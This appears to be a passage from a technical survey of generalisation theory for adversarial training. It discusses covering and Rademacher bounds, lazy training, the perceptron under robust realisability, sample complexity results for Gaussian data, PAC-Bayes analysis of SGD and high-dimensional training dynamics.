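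The simplest bound of this kind covers the parameters directly. Suppose that $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and is $L$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, and that the model has $P$ parameters. At most $(3R/u)^P$ balls of radius $u \le R$ cover the whole class. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap at the centres, and the Lipschitz property extends the bound to the points in between. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model in the class satisfies

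$$\text{robust gap} \le 2Lu + \sqrt{\frac{P\log(3R/u) + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 50{,}000$ and $L = R = 1$, the bound is about $0.09$ for a model with 100 parameters. For an 18-layer image network with 11 million parameters, it exceeds 10, although the gap cannot exceed 1.

In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026, circulated in 2022) use covering numbers to derive what they describe as the first bound on this complexity for deep networks. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, existing bounds for deep networks either concern a surrogate loss or are notably looser than bounds for standard learning. The looser bounds depend more strongly on the network's width or the input dimension.

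Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, bound the expected adversarial loss in terms of its average on the training set, the complexity of the model class and the set of perturbations. A grid shows how the set of perturbations can affect such a bound. Suppose $g$ changes by at most $L_x$ times the change in the input, and every permitted input is within distance $u$ of a grid point. Then checking only the grid points gives $h$ to within $L_x u$. The grid needs on the order of $(\varepsilon/u)^d$ points, but many covering bounds depend only on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to $d$. Mustafa and colleagues also criticise earlier analyses for covering only attacks that add a perturbation to the input.

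Mustafa and colleagues obtain faster rates for losses that are smooth in the network's output, rather than in $\theta$. When a smooth, non-negative loss is low, its slope is small, so small changes in the output barely affect it. Taking the maximum over inputs preserves this property, because the comparison between two models can again use the same input.

Better covers cannot eliminate the dependence on the dimension $d$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. For ReLU networks with bounded weight matrices, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the attacked scores is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. This is expected because two ReLU units can reproduce a linear score $u$ as $\max(u, 0) - \max(-u, 0)$, so networks inherit the dimension dependence of linear classifiers.

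For some function classes, taking the maximum over attacks adds little complexity. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers all bounded functions $f$ that are Lipschitz in the input, with the squared loss. The worst loss at $x$ comes from either the highest or the lowest value of $f$ in the ball around $x$. As functions of $x$, both values are bounded and Lipschitz with the same constants as $f$, so they belong to the original class. The attack therefore at most doubles the complexity. But the class is far too large to give a useful bound for images, because its complexity falls only as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions. Halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many CIFAR-10 images.

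### The cost of covering every model

A uniform bound applies to every model in the class, so one can learn little from it about any particular way of training. If the class contains both the best network from a training run and the overfitted network at the end, both get the same bound. One can make the bound vary between epochs by measuring the weights after training and using a smaller class for the network with smaller weights. However, two networks with weights of the same size still get the same bound, even if they were trained with different step sizes, stopping times or attacks.

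More and colleagues make the related criticism that the complexity of the whole class is too coarse a measure when the training loss is low. They instead use local Rademacher complexity, which is measured over only the models with small loss and does not use the training trajectory.

Yin and colleagues argue that Rademacher complexity is a tight measure of uniform convergence. A high complexity therefore means that some model in the class has a large generalisation gap, though training may not produce that model.

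### Proofs that restrict the model or the data

Other proofs cover adversarial training itself, but only in settings simple enough to control the maximum in the adversarial loss. As Zhang, Wang and Arora point out, many of these proofs are for linear models with a convex loss, where a formula gives the worst input. Others are for lazy training, where the weights of a very wide network stay so close to their starting values that the loss is almost convex in the weights.

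*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) shows that lazy training is a poor setting for studying robustness, because lazily trained networks can generalise well on unaltered data and still fail under an attack that takes a single gradient step. A rough calculation for a random two-layer ReLU network shows why. With standard Gaussian hidden weights, output weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ and an input of length $\|x\|$, the output is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt2$, while its gradient in the input has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$. A step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is therefore enough to change the sign of the output, and for a CIFAR-10 image this is under 2% of the image's length. Lazy training changes the weights too little to remove this sensitivity.

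A third group assumes that a robust classifier exists, which theorists call robust realisability. The perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classification, shows how much this assumption can do. Suppose that some unit vector $\theta^*$ gives the correct label a score of at least $\gamma$ on every permitted input, and that these inputs have length at most $B$. Start at $\theta = 0$, and whenever the attack finds an input $x'$ that the model gets wrong, add $yx'$ to $\theta$. Each correction raises $\langle\theta, \theta^*\rangle$ by at least $\gamma$ and $\|\theta\|^2$ by at most $B^2$. After $k$ corrections,

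$$k\gamma \le \langle\theta, \theta^*\rangle \le \|\theta\| \le B\sqrt k,$$

so there are never more than $(B/\gamma)^2$ corrections. If every example is new, the robust error averaged over the run is at most $(B/\gamma)^2/n$ in expectation. With $B = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $n = 50{,}000$, this is $0.002$. The attacked input can jump freely between steps, because the proof follows only one run.

Zhang, Wang and Arora cite two papers from 2024 that prove guarantees for adversarially trained neural networks under assumptions of this kind. One assumes robust realisability, and the other assumes that a linear classifier can separate the classes except for some noise. Zhang, Wang and Arora call both assumptions restrictive.

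Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, specify the data completely. Each image consists of a few patches. One patch holds a fixed signal $\mu$ for its class, and the others hold Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ at right angles to the signals. The model is a simplified transformer with a logistic loss, and the attack finds the exact maximum. If the attacker can change each patch by at most $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length, then under their conditions training drives the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust test error is at most

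$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\| - \varepsilon)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for a constant $C$. The attack acts like a reduction in the strength of the signal. At moderate radii it also stops the attention layer from learning, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The theorem requires the dimension of each patch to exceed the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 images, that is more than 2.5 billion.

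### Robust learning can need more data

Some of the difficulty of robust generalisation is unrelated to non-smoothness. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues studied two classes whose inputs follow spherical Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions. According to Yin and colleagues' summary of the result, standard classification needs only a constant number of examples, but robust classification under an $\ell_\infty$ attack needs on the order of $\sqrt d$. This requirement applies to every learning algorithm, including those that never compute a gradient of $h$.

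A simple algorithm shows where the extra requirement comes from. Let the two class means be $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where all 10,000 coordinates of $\mu$ equal 1, and let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation 5. The algorithm averages $yx$ over the training set to estimate $\mu$, then uses this average as the weights of a linear classifier. With one training example, the standard error is already below $0.01\%$, because the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds up its score.

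An attacker who can change each coordinate by $0.5$ prevents this cancellation by pushing every coordinate against the sign of its weight, even where the weight is mostly noise. The classifier trained on one example then fails almost every time. With ten examples the weights are less noisy, and the robust error falls to about $0.4\%$. This calculation does not involve training steps, so a smoother loss would not have helped.

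### Following the training directly

PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single model. In a common form, the average gap over a distribution $Q$ is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $P$ is a distribution that the theorist fixes before seeing the data, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from it. The inequality requires a bounded loss but no smoothness. Unlike a uniform bound, it can depend on the training algorithm through $Q$.

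Xu and Zhang use this framework to follow SGD with momentum through time. They derive formulas for the mean and covariance of the parameters, both after the training settles and while these quantities are still changing. The simplest case, without momentum, shows how the step size affects the spread. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $a$ and the gradient noise has variance $c$, the variance of the parameters settles at

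$$\frac{\alpha c}{a(2 - \alpha a)}.$$

With $a = c = 1$, cutting the step size from $0.1$ to $0.01$ lowers this variance from about $0.053$ to $0.005$.

The dynamics depend on the curvature of $h$, which reintroduces an assumption about its shape. Measurements of curvature can also miss the kinks that the maximum creates. Xu and Zhang also use the framework to explain adversarial weight perturbation. They argue that it narrows the robust gap by suppressing the directions of highest curvature, but that too strong a penalty can make optimisation worse.

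Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, predicts the expected adversarial loss during training instead of bounding it. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussians, and SGD draws a new example at every step. The loss depends on the input only through the score $\langle\theta, x\rangle$, which an $\ell_2$ attacker can shift by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. Sabelli can therefore replace the maximisation over $d$ coordinates with one over a single number and solve it exactly. As $d$ grows, the expected adversarial loss of a run approaches a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations.

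Individual losses may have kinks in this analysis, and they need not be Lipschitz everywhere, so it covers the squared loss. However, Sabelli assumes that the average loss over the data has a continuous gradient. The averaging can supply this smoothness. For linear regression without label noise, averaging the adversarial squared loss over Gaussian inputs gives

$$s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; s\,\varepsilon\|\theta\| + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2,$$

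where $s$ is the standard deviation of the prediction error. The kinks at exact fits lie in different places for different examples and average out, which leaves kinks only where $\theta = 0$ or $s = 0$. Sabelli starts training away from zero and ends the analysis at the first point where Danskin's theorem fails to give a gradient.

In this regression problem, Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser, although a constant step size can guarantee this in standard training without label noise. In that standard setting, the steps shrink because every example's gradient vanishes at the solution. In adversarial training, these gradients generally do not vanish at the solution, so a constant step size keeps moving the parameters. Up to constants, the adversarial loss evolves as it would under standard least squares with a step size and a weight penalty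 that both adapt during training.

Every example is new, so Sabelli's curves describe the loss on new data and there is no training set to overfit. The averaging argument also depends on the attack. It fails for a linear model under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, where all examples share the same kinks.
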